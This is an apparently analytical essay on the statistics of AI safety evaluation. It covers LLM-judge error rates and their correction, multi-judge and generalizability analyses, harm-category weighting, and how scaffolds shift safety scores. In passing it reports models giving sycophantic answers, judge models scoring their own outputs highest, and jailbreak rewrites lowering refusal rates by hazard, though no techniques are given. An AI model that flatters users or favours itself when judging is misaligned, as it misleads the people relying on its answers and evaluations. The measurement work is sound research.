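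$$\text{observed unsafe rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

For a very safe model, $\theta$ is close to zero and nearly everything depends on the second term.

### The judge in the Aymara evaluation

Contreras checked Aymara's judge against a human rater, who labelled 226 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Eighty of the responses were unsafe. The judge's recall (sensitivity) was 0.91 and its precision was 0.89, so 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

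Contreras gives no false-alarm rate, but simple arithmetic supplies one. The judge caught about 73 of the 80 unsafe responses. If those 73 were 89% of its flags, it flagged 82 responses, 9 of them wrongly. Nine out of 146 safe responses is about 6%. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would then appear to have a rate of

$$0.01 \times 0.91 + 0.99 \times 0.062 \approx 0.07$$

or 7%, and most of its apparent failures would be the judge's mistakes. A model with a true rate of 50% would appear at 49%, so the same judge would be almost exactly right about a much worse model.

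The 6% is a rough figure because it rests on only nine false alarms, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 3% to 11%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the judge flagged 36% of it but only 27% of the full set of responses, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. If flagged responses were overrepresented, reweighting the sample to correct for this lowers the false-alarm rate to about 4%.

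The false-alarm rate also can't be 6% in every category. On misinformation, the judge flagged only 4.3% of the responses from all 20 models. A 6% false-alarm rate would have produced more flags than that even if every response were safe. If the overall rate is right, the judge's false-alarm rate must be above 6% in some other categories. The validation sample has only about 23 responses per category, too few to identify those categories.

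### Equal and unequal errors

If the judge is equally accurate on two models, the gap it reports is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. For Aymara's judge, this factor is about 0.85, so the 34-point gap between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R would correspond to a true gap of about 40 points. Equal errors shrink differences but do not create or reverse them. They also leave an additive table of percentages additive, since every cell shrinks by the same factor and shifts by the same amount. (In log-odds they can create an interaction, because they distort scores near 100 the most.)

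Unequal errors harm the comparison more than equal ones. Suppose two hypothetical models, D and E, both have true safety scores of 90 on fraud and on privacy. The judge catches 90% of unsafe responses. It normally flags 2% of safe responses as unsafe, but sometimes flags 12%. The higher rate might occur because model E repeats each harmful request before declining it, and the judge mistakes the repetition for help.

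| Where the false-alarm rate is 12% | D, fraud | D, privacy | E, fraud | E, privacy | False finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 | None |
| Model E | 89.2 | 89.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | Main effect of models |
| Privacy | 89.2 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 80.2 | Main effect of categories |
| Model E on privacy | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 80.2 | Interaction, with smaller main effects |

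Adding more prompts does not remove these errors, and it makes the false findings look more certain. The false gap of 9 points is 1.8 times its standard error with 100 prompts per cell and 5.6 times with 1,000.

Small differences in the judge's error rates between models matter when scores are close. The top six models in the Aymara evaluation are within about 3 points of one another, and a difference of less than 4 points in false-alarm rates could produce that whole spread. The human rater saw about 11 responses from each model, far too few to detect such a difference.

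High overall accuracy does not rule out error rates that differ between the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then compared how often different follow-up prompts led them to make unsupported claims. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a summary of precision and recall) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another. Each of these rates comes from only 20 to 38 responses, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

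Crayton's comparison on matched cases is stronger evidence. Telling a model that it surely knows the answer seemed to increase unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. When a second language model relabelled the same 300 pairs of responses, the increase was only 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference between these two estimates runs from 1.3 to 12.8 points. No human labelled the responses, so we know that the two scorers give different estimates, but not whether the second is correct.

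Errors can also cluster on particular questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of its decisions, almost always because it was too lenient. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and withheld credit for only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors. If a safety judge's errors cluster like this, a few prompts whose responses it misjudges can lower the score of a whole category.

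KR-20, a common reliability statistic that measures consistency across the lines of a checklist, did not reveal these errors. It was 0.522 calculated from the judge's labels and 0.523 from the correct ones. With one judge and one set of instructions, an analyst has no variation to trace to the judge. To measure the judge's errors, evaluators need either to have correct labels or to vary the judge or its instructions.

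### Correcting the scores with human labels

With correct labels for a sample of responses, evaluators can estimate the judge's sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ and solve the formula for the true unsafe rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way of choosing which responses to label so that the interval is narrower.

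Claude Haiku 3.5 had an observed unsafe rate of 13.8%. Correcting it with the rates from Aymara's validation sample lowers it to about 9%, which raises the safety score from 86 to 91. The standard error also rises, from about 2.3 to 3.5 points, because $\hat s$ and $\hat f$ are estimates. Even with unlimited prompts, it would be about 2.2 points because the human-labelled sample is small.

For misinformation, the same correction gives an unsafe rate of about −2%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had a similar problem when checking whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the sample contained only three recommended films that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

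Applying the same $\hat s$ and $\hat f$ to every model also doesn't help determine whether two models differ, because it multiplies the gap between them and the gap's sampling error by the same factor. The result stays about as significant as before. To remove a false difference, evaluators need separate error rates for each model. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 6% with a standard error of 2 points takes about 145 safe responses. Doing this for 20 models would require at least 2,900 human labels, while the entire Aymara evaluation has 4,520 responses.

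In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effects of using the same judge error rates for different models to reduce labelling. The denominator $s - f$, or Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of a corrected score grows roughly as $1/J^2$, and any difference in the judge's error rates between models is multiplied by $1/J$.

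Fiedler used answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. When Mistral Large was the judge, $J$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, a correction that applied the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations where $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this correction gave results further from the truth than the raw labels did.

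An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar y_{\text{human}}$ is the unsafe rate from the human labels. The bracketed term is the judge's unsafe rate on the remaining responses minus its rate on the human-labelled ones, and the analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. When the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is small, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and stays stable. In Fiedler's simulations, the estimate's 95% confidence intervals had close to 95% coverage even with a poor judge, but the method generally needs human-labelled responses from every model.

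Crayton's results show that correcting a judge's errors with few labels can leave the estimate too imprecise to establish a difference. In another comparison, the follow-up prompt stated firmly that the invented thing existed and requested a direct answer. Automatic scoring gave an increase of 11.3 points. A correction using 48 labelled responses for each kind of prompt reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Relabelling all 300 pairs took about six times as many labels and gave an increase of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8, which, unlike the corrected interval, excludes zero.

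### Using several judges

If the same judge labels every response, any leniency towards a particular model becomes part of that model's average score, and no analysis of the table can separate that leniency from the model's actual safety. If several judges label the same responses, the analyst can add judge as a third factor, alongside model and category. The model-by-judge interaction then measures how much the differences between models depend on the judge.

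Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, used such a design, although not to measure safety. They evaluated five models, which also served as the judges, on two benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, has 80 questions and a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered every question ten times.
- MindEval has 50 simulated mental health support conversations and a scale from 1 to 5. Each model repeated every conversation five times, and the overall score includes safety along with empathy and clinical quality.

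All five judges scored every response, which gave 4,000 scores per model on MT-Bench and 1,250 on MindEval. For each model separately, Zhu and colleagues divided the variance of the scores among prompts, repeated responses to the same prompt, judges and a residual. With $n$ prompts, $m$ responses to each and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{\text{tot}}$, the variance of the model's average score is

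$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

The number of prompts appears in every term except the last. The figures for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench illustrate the consequence:

| Source | Variance of a single score | Variance of the average (80 prompts, one response each, one judge) |
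|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.634 | 0.008 |
| Repeated responses | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Judges | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Residual | 0.564 | 0.007 |

Prompts are the largest source of variance in single scores, but averaging over 80 of them makes their contribution tiny. On MT-Bench, the choice of judge accounts for over 94% of the variance of the average score for each of the five models.

That figure overstates the problem for comparisons. A judge that gives everyone low marks changes each model's average but not the gaps between them. The average score from each judge on MT-Bench, taken over all questions and responses, makes it possible to separate general strictness from favouritism:

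| Model | Qwen as judge | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Zhu and colleagues do not report a two-way analysis of these 25 averages, but one calculated from the table gives a sum of squares of 10.0 for models, 8.1 for judges and 5.2 for their interaction. About three-fifths of the variation between judges is therefore general strictness, which cancels when the same judges score every model. The remaining two-fifths is interaction, which still affects the comparison between models.

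With the interaction as the error term, F for models is 7.7 (p about 0.001), so the models differ by more than the judges' disagreements can explain. Most of this difference comes from the low scores of Llama and Qwen. For the top three models alone, F is 0.6, and their order depends on the judge. GPT-5.2 placed itself first by almost half a point. Qwen scored itself as tied for first, although the full panel ranked it last.

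Zhu and colleagues propose assigning the judges in rotation, so that each scores an equal share of the responses. This requires no more scores than using a single judge, and the differences in the judges' average strictness cancel. They tested it by repeatedly drawing five judge scores per question from the full data and checking whether the top model matched the full panel's top model. On MT-Bench, the top model differed 51% of the time with a single randomly chosen judge and 20% with rotation. Using 50 scores per question did not reduce the single judge's rate, but it reduced the rate for rotation to 0.2%. On MindEval, the single judge disagreed with the panel about 20% of the time, and rotation never did. Rotation recovers the panel's average opinion, so it cannot remove a bias that all five judges share.

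### A limit that more prompts cannot lift

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) calculates how much adding prompts can help when there is only one judge. The study measured the general quality of responses, not their safety, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a new set that Anand selected because models scored differently on it. For the public benchmarks, Anand compared 42 systems, consisting of 14 models under three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored each response three times.

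Anand's measurement model has terms for the system, the prompt, the judge, all their interactions, and run-to-run variation. It requires repeated runs because a single run cannot separate the three-way interaction from run-to-run variation. The service that relayed the requests returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which at first made the judges seem perfectly consistent. Other evaluators could also mistake stored replies for new ones if they do not check.

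All the systems share the same prompts and judges, so general difficulty and strictness cancel in a comparison. With $n$ prompts, $k$ judges and $r$ runs, the remaining error variance of a system's score is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{SP}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SJ}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SPJ}}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{nkr}$$

where $S$, $P$ and $J$ stand for system, prompt and judge. The *generalizability coefficient* compares this error with the real variance between systems, $\sigma^2_S$:

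$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

A value near 1 means that the differences between systems would hold up with other prompts and judges of the same kind, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. With one judge and unlimited prompts, every error term except the system-by-judge interaction disappears, so the coefficient can't rise above $\sigma^2_S/(\sigma^2_S+\sigma^2_{SJ})$. Anand estimated this ceiling for two sets of judges:

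| Prompts | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The nine judges include an outdated judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different service. With the six current judges, three of the four ceilings are above 0.8, and the ceiling for MT-Bench is 0.798. A single judge could not reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of prompts, but five judges would reach it with 30 prompts. The 25 averages from Zhu and colleagues imply a ceiling of about 0.57 for a single judge on MT-Bench. Their panel also included a weak judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, so this is consistent with Anand's figure of 0.60.

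When Anand asked judges which of two responses was better instead of asking for a score, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. But a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first, so evaluators who use this method need to show each pair in both orders.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Anand also examined SummEval, a set of summaries that human experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 prompts to nine judges and 50 prompts raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

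### Judges and their instructions on a safety benchmark

Messing did measure safety judgments. Four models responded to 36 prompts from AILuminate, and three judges labelled the 141 usable responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging instructions. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.) The variance of the average safety rating came mainly from these sources:

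| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on average, but its effect differed between judges. An evaluator who looked only at each wording's average across judges would wrongly conclude that wording does not matter. The response-by-judge interaction means that the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe, not only about how many.

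The three sources that involve the judge make up 73% of the variance. That share ranged from 68% to 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time. Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many judge calls. Using all five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would reduce it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as one judge with one wording.

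These percentages describe the uncertainty of an average safety rating, not of a gap between models, because Messing's analysis leaves out the model-by-judge interaction. A judge's strictness would largely cancel in a comparison, as it did on MT-Bench, but favouritism towards particular models would not. Zhu and colleagues measured favouritism in ratings of general quality, and Anand measured it in ratings of mental health support. None of the three studies measured the model-by-judge interaction on harmful requests.

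To measure the model-by-judge interaction, an analyst could have two more judges label the 4,520 existing responses in the Aymara evaluation, then use the model-by-judge mean square as the error term for models. The additional judges should come from different developers, since Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family. A human-labelled sample would still be needed to detect errors that all the judges share.

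## What does an average over harm categories hide?

Every average over harm categories gives each category a weight. If the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the overall score of model $i$ is

$$\bar y_i = \sum_j w_j\, y_{ij}$$

A plain row mean gives every category the same weight, which is a choice to treat a point lost on misinformation as equal to a point lost on weapons.

### How the weights decide the ranking

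Suppose evaluators test two hypothetical models, X and Y, on 500 prompts in three categories:

| | Weapons | Fraud | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Model X | 84 | 94 | 92 |
| Model Y | 96 | 85 | 86 |

X leads by 9 points on fraud and 6 on privacy but trails by 12 on weapons. The ranking depends on the rule for combining the three scores (the severity weights and usage shares are invented too):

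| Rule | Weights for weapons, fraud, privacy | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per category | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 90.0 | 89.0 | X |
| Equal weight per prompt | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 92.4 | 86.4 | X |
| Expected use | 0.01, 0.39, 0.60 | 92.7 | 85.7 | X |
| Severity | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 87.6 | 91.8 | Y |
| Worst category | lowest score only | 84 | 85 | Y |

Weighting by expected use suits a company that wants to know how many unsafe responses its customers will receive, but it requires usage records that outside evaluators rarely have. Weighting by severity suits someone more worried about a few disastrous responses than about many minor ones. No statistical method can supply severity weights, because they are judgments about how much worse one harm is than another. Weighting every prompt equally is the hardest rule to justify, because each category's weight then depends on how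 many of its prompts happen to be in the benchmark.

Scoring a model by its worst category stops a high score on fraud from making up for a low one on weapons. However, the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below the true lowest score. If a model's true score is 90 in each of ten categories, and each category has 25 prompts, its lowest observed score will be about 80 on average.

The weights also affect precision. If the responses are independent, the standard error of the gap between X and Y is 1.9 points when all prompts have equal weight and 3.6 points with the severity weights, which put 60% of the total weight on only 50 prompts. X's six-point lead with equal weights is therefore about three standard errors, while Y's 4.2-point lead with severity weights is little more than one.

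Analysts who can't agree on weights can still report the weights at which the models' order changes. If fraud and privacy share the remaining weight equally, X leads until weapons get more than 38% of the total. In other cases, no weights can reverse the order. For example, GPT-5 scores at least as high as Grok-4 on all five benchmarks in the HELM table.

### Choosing the categories

Suppose the benchmark split weapons into two categories, chemical weapons and explosives, and X still scored 84 and Y 96 in each. With equal weight per category, X would now average 88.5 and Y 90.8, reversing their order even though neither model's responses had changed.

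In an equal-weight average, the way a benchmark divides harms into categories determines how much each harm counts. AILuminate covers twelve hazards, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Three of them are child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes and sexual content, so sexual harms would get a quarter of the weight, while all non-violent crimes, including fraud and theft, would together get a twelfth.

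In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the prompts of five open safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, GretelAI and AILuminate. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, grouped them into clusters and had GPT-4 label the clusters with harms such as hate, self-harm and criminal planning.

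The GretelAI dataset concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Bennion and colleagues did not score any models, but with equal weight per prompt, a model that handles privacy badly and self-harm well would score lower on GretelAI than on WildGuardMix, even if the two datasets were equally difficult within each harm.

The number of categories was also partly a judgement. One criterion supported five clusters and another six, and Bennion and colleagues chose six partly because an existing list of harms led them to expect more. Their silhouette score, which measures cluster separation on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.47, so the boundaries were far from sharp. They weighted the five datasets equally and list this as a limitation because it ignored how likely or important different harms are in use.

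### Generalizability theory

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, a different selection of harms might produce a different ranking. The generalizability coefficient, which Anand used to study judges, can also estimate how closely a ranking would stay the same with other categories. An analyst can calculate it from the mean squares of a two-way analysis. The coefficient comes from *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book.

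The first step is to find the variance components. With categories treated as random, subtracting the residual mean square from the one for models and dividing by the number of categories gives the variance between models. The same calculation for categories divides by the number of models. For the 20 models and ten categories of the Aymara evaluation, the components are:

$$\sigma^2_M = \frac{1069-166}{10} \approx 90, \qquad \sigma^2_C = \frac{9553-166}{20} \approx 469, \qquad \sigma^2_R = 166$$

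The square roots are easier to interpret. True model averages have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and category averages about 22.

Whether the large category component matters depends on how people use the score. In a ranking, all the models face the same categories, so a hard selection lowers every average equally and only the residual causes errors. The coefficient for a mean over $n$ categories is

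$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_R/n}$$

For ten categories this is 90/(90 + 16.6), or about 0.84. (When $n$ is the number of categories tested, the formula reduces to $1 - 1/F$, with the F ratio for models from the two-way analysis.)

A rule such as "deploy only models that score at least 80" uses the absolute score, which a hard or easy selection of categories shifts directly. The stricter coefficient for this purpose, the *index of dependability*, counts the category component as error:

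$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + (\sigma^2_C + \sigma^2_R)/n}$$

For the Aymara evaluation it is 90/(90 + 63.5), or about 0.59. The same formulas predict the effect of testing fewer or more categories of the same kind:

| Categories | For ranking models | For absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Ranking models with a reliability of 0.8 takes eight harm categories, but measuring their absolute scores with the same reliability takes 29. With ten categories, an absolute score has a standard error of about 8 points (the square root of 63.5). Claude Haiku 3.5 averaged 86.2, which is less than one standard error above a threshold of 80, so it may not be above the threshold if the threshold is meant to cover harms like these in general.

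The estimate of the category component is rough because it comes from only ten categories. Dropping privacy and impersonation would lower it from 469 to about 200, if the residual stayed the same.

### Why a coefficient of 0.84 does not order the top six

The six highest Aymara averages lie within 3.1 points of one another. The coefficient of 0.84 is for all 20 models, whose averages span 34 points, and most of the reliable variation is between models at the top of the table and models at the bottom.

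The relative error variance of each average is 16.6, so the standard error of a gap between two models is $\sqrt{2 \times 16.6}$, or 5.8 points. The largest gap among the top six is 3.1 points, about half of that. Six averages within that range can't have a variance above 2.9, much less than the 16.6 expected from error alone. Choosing the six highest out of 20 makes them look more alike than they are, but the scores still contain no usable evidence about their order.

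Adding prompts in the same ten categories would only help show which model is safer on those ten. The standard error for that comparison is currently about 3.5 points at most, which is still more than the 3.1-point gap. To establish a gap of that size over harms in general, evaluators would need about 133 categories, even for a single comparison planned in advance.

### Six models in four configurations

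The conditions of a test also affect safety scores. People often use a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits a task into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores from direct prompting still hold inside scaffolds. He registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data and scored 60,112 responses from the February 2026 versions of six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

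The prompts came from four sources. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model's stated opinion shifts towards the user's. The fourth source combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which both test for needless refusals.

Each model answered the prompts in four configurations:

- Direct: one call to the model.
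- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers.

Compared with direct prompting, the scaffolds changed the safety score by these amounts, in percentage points:

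| Benchmark | Prompts | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All responses | 2,617 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold's average loss, shown in the bottom row, falls within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating two configurations as equivalent. Yet the scaffold lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points, and that drop is itself an average of two opposite effects. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those where it does.

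The bottom row gives each response equal weight, so BBQ and TruthfulQA make up most of the total. With equal weight per benchmark, the loss under map-reduce would be about 5.2 points instead of 7.3.

Part of that loss occurred because BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from the sub-questions. When Gringras restored the options for 200 prompts from these two benchmarks, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. The fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

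### Opposite changes on the same prompts

On sycophancy, the average score over five models hardly moved under map-reduce, rising from 33.8 to 34.2. The individual models changed much more:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
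| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

With about 500 prompts per cell, the changes for Opus and Llama are roughly five and seven times their standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A company that chose Opus for its score of 49 and then ran it in this scaffold would have lost Opus's whole advantage over GPT-5.2 and Mistral.

Gringras suggests a possible reason. Final answers were more often sycophantic when the sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Opus repeated such details in half of its sub-question sets and Llama in a quarter. But DeepSeek repeated them most often, in 58%, and lost only 4.2 points. The comparison is also observational, so the repeated details may not have caused the change.

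### Small shares of variance and large effects

Gringras also divided the variance of the individual safe/unsafe labels among its sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The 0.5% of variance attributed to scaffolds includes the 7.3-point drop under map-reduce, or about one more unsafe response in every 14. The share is small because single labels vary so much. When 74% of responses are safe, the variance of one label is about 1,900 squared points, compared with about 9 among the four scaffold averages. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the label variation but not the scaffold effect, so a factor with a small share of variance can still matter in practice.

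The 15.1% for benchmarks needs similar care, because part of the difference between the four benchmarks comes from their different definitions of a safe response.

For ranking models, the interaction between model and benchmark matters more than either of those figures. It is larger than the main effect of models, so the models' order depends considerably on the benchmark.

### A coefficient estimated from five models

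To estimate a generalizability coefficient, Gringras treated both benchmarks and configurations as random. With four of each, the formula becomes

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MB}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MBS,e}}{16}}$$

where $M$, $B$ and $S$ stand for model, benchmark and scaffold, and the last term combines the three-way interaction with error. The result was 0.251. The estimated standard deviation of the true model averages was about 2.6 points, while the standard deviation of the error in an average was about 4.5.

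The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite score could be anywhere from worthless to quite good for ranking models. Gringras concludes that the data do not justify using a single composite to decide whether to deploy a model. That is fair, but the interval does not show that a composite is unreliable either. The opposite changes on sycophancy are stronger evidence against relying on the average, because they don't depend on this coefficient.

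The interval is wide mainly because only five models had complete data, and five averages give only a rough estimate of the variance between models. For the Aymara evaluation, which has 20 models, the usual interval for a coefficient, which assumes normal errors, runs from about 0.72 to 0.93. With the same mean squares from only five models, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.98. The six-model HELM table has a coefficient of 0.37 and an interval from 0 to 0.90, slightly wider than the one in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

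Gringras obtained the interval by drawing five models at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. A typical draw contains only three or four different models, so the interval is rough. The estimate also depends on which data are included. Dropping sycophancy raises it to 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini despite its missing scores gives 0.37. With the data from before the exclusions, it is zero. All three intervals include zero. Testing eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to an estimated 0.51, but that projection uses the same uncertain components.

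It is unsurprising that the coefficient is lower than in the Aymara evaluation, since stereotypes, misconceptions, flattery and needless refusals have less in common than Aymara's ten categories, which all count unsafe responses to adversarial prompts.

### Missing scores and scoring rules

Gemini has no sycophancy scores because Gringras excluded all 2,000 of its sycophancy responses, which an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced. With direct prompting, Gemini's published average is 89.6 and Opus's is 85.2, but Gemini's average omits sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores. On the three benchmarks that both models completed, Opus would average about 94, ahead of Gemini.

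The question format can also change the models' ranking. Gringras tested 70 sycophancy questions as both multiple choice and free answer. GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple choice, with 57 to Opus's 42, but with free answers Opus scored 75 and GPT-5.2 scored 60. A program read the multiple-choice letters and a language model judged the free answers, so some of the change may come from the scoring rather than the models' behaviour.

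For XSTest and OR-Bench, Gringras compared two scoring rules directly. An earlier version of the paper had identified refusals by typical phrases, and the revised version used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The two methods agreed only moderately beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Of five exploratory findings, the phrase rule would have created, reversed or overstated four:

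- DeepSeek's change on borderline requests went from −14.2 points under the phrase rule to +3.6 with the judge.
- A 28.6-point fall in a measure of exact agreement became zero. The paper calls this a reversal too, although the effect vanished without changing sign.
- The rate at which intermediate steps leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A distinction between three types of safety behaviour held on clear-cut requests but not on borderline ones.

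Only the drop in needless refusals under map-reduce stayed about the same, at 15.3 points with the phrase rule and 13.7 with the judge. The judge agreed with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on about 95% of a sample, but there were no human labels to check which was right.

Opus was also the main tool for building the evaluation software, which could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

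### Results by hazard at MLCommons

MLCommons gives each system an overall AILuminate grade and a separate grade for each hazard. The grades compare a system's share of violating responses with that of a reference made from two of the safest small open models. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share, and "Poor" means more than three times that share. In version 1.0, four of 15 systems were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

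An overall grade can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reference system's violation rate is 2% on every hazard, and another system's is 1% on eleven hazards and 13% on the twelfth. If each hazard has the same number of prompts, the second system's overall rate is also 2%, so its overall grade is Good. But its grade on the twelfth hazard is Poor, with a rate more than six times the reference rate.

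Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published scores by hazard for eight open-weight models. They used 24 harmful prompts for each of eleven hazards, first unmodified and then rewritten with eleven jailbreak techniques meant to get around refusals. Averaged over the models, the safety scores were:

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
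| Violent crimes | 98.4 | 83.3 | −15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 96.4 | 82.2 | −14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 94.8 | 85.2 | −9.6 |
| Sex-related crimes | 92.7 | 83.1 | −9.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 91.2 | 79.6 | −11.6 |
| Defamation | 88.5 | 80.3 | −8.3 |
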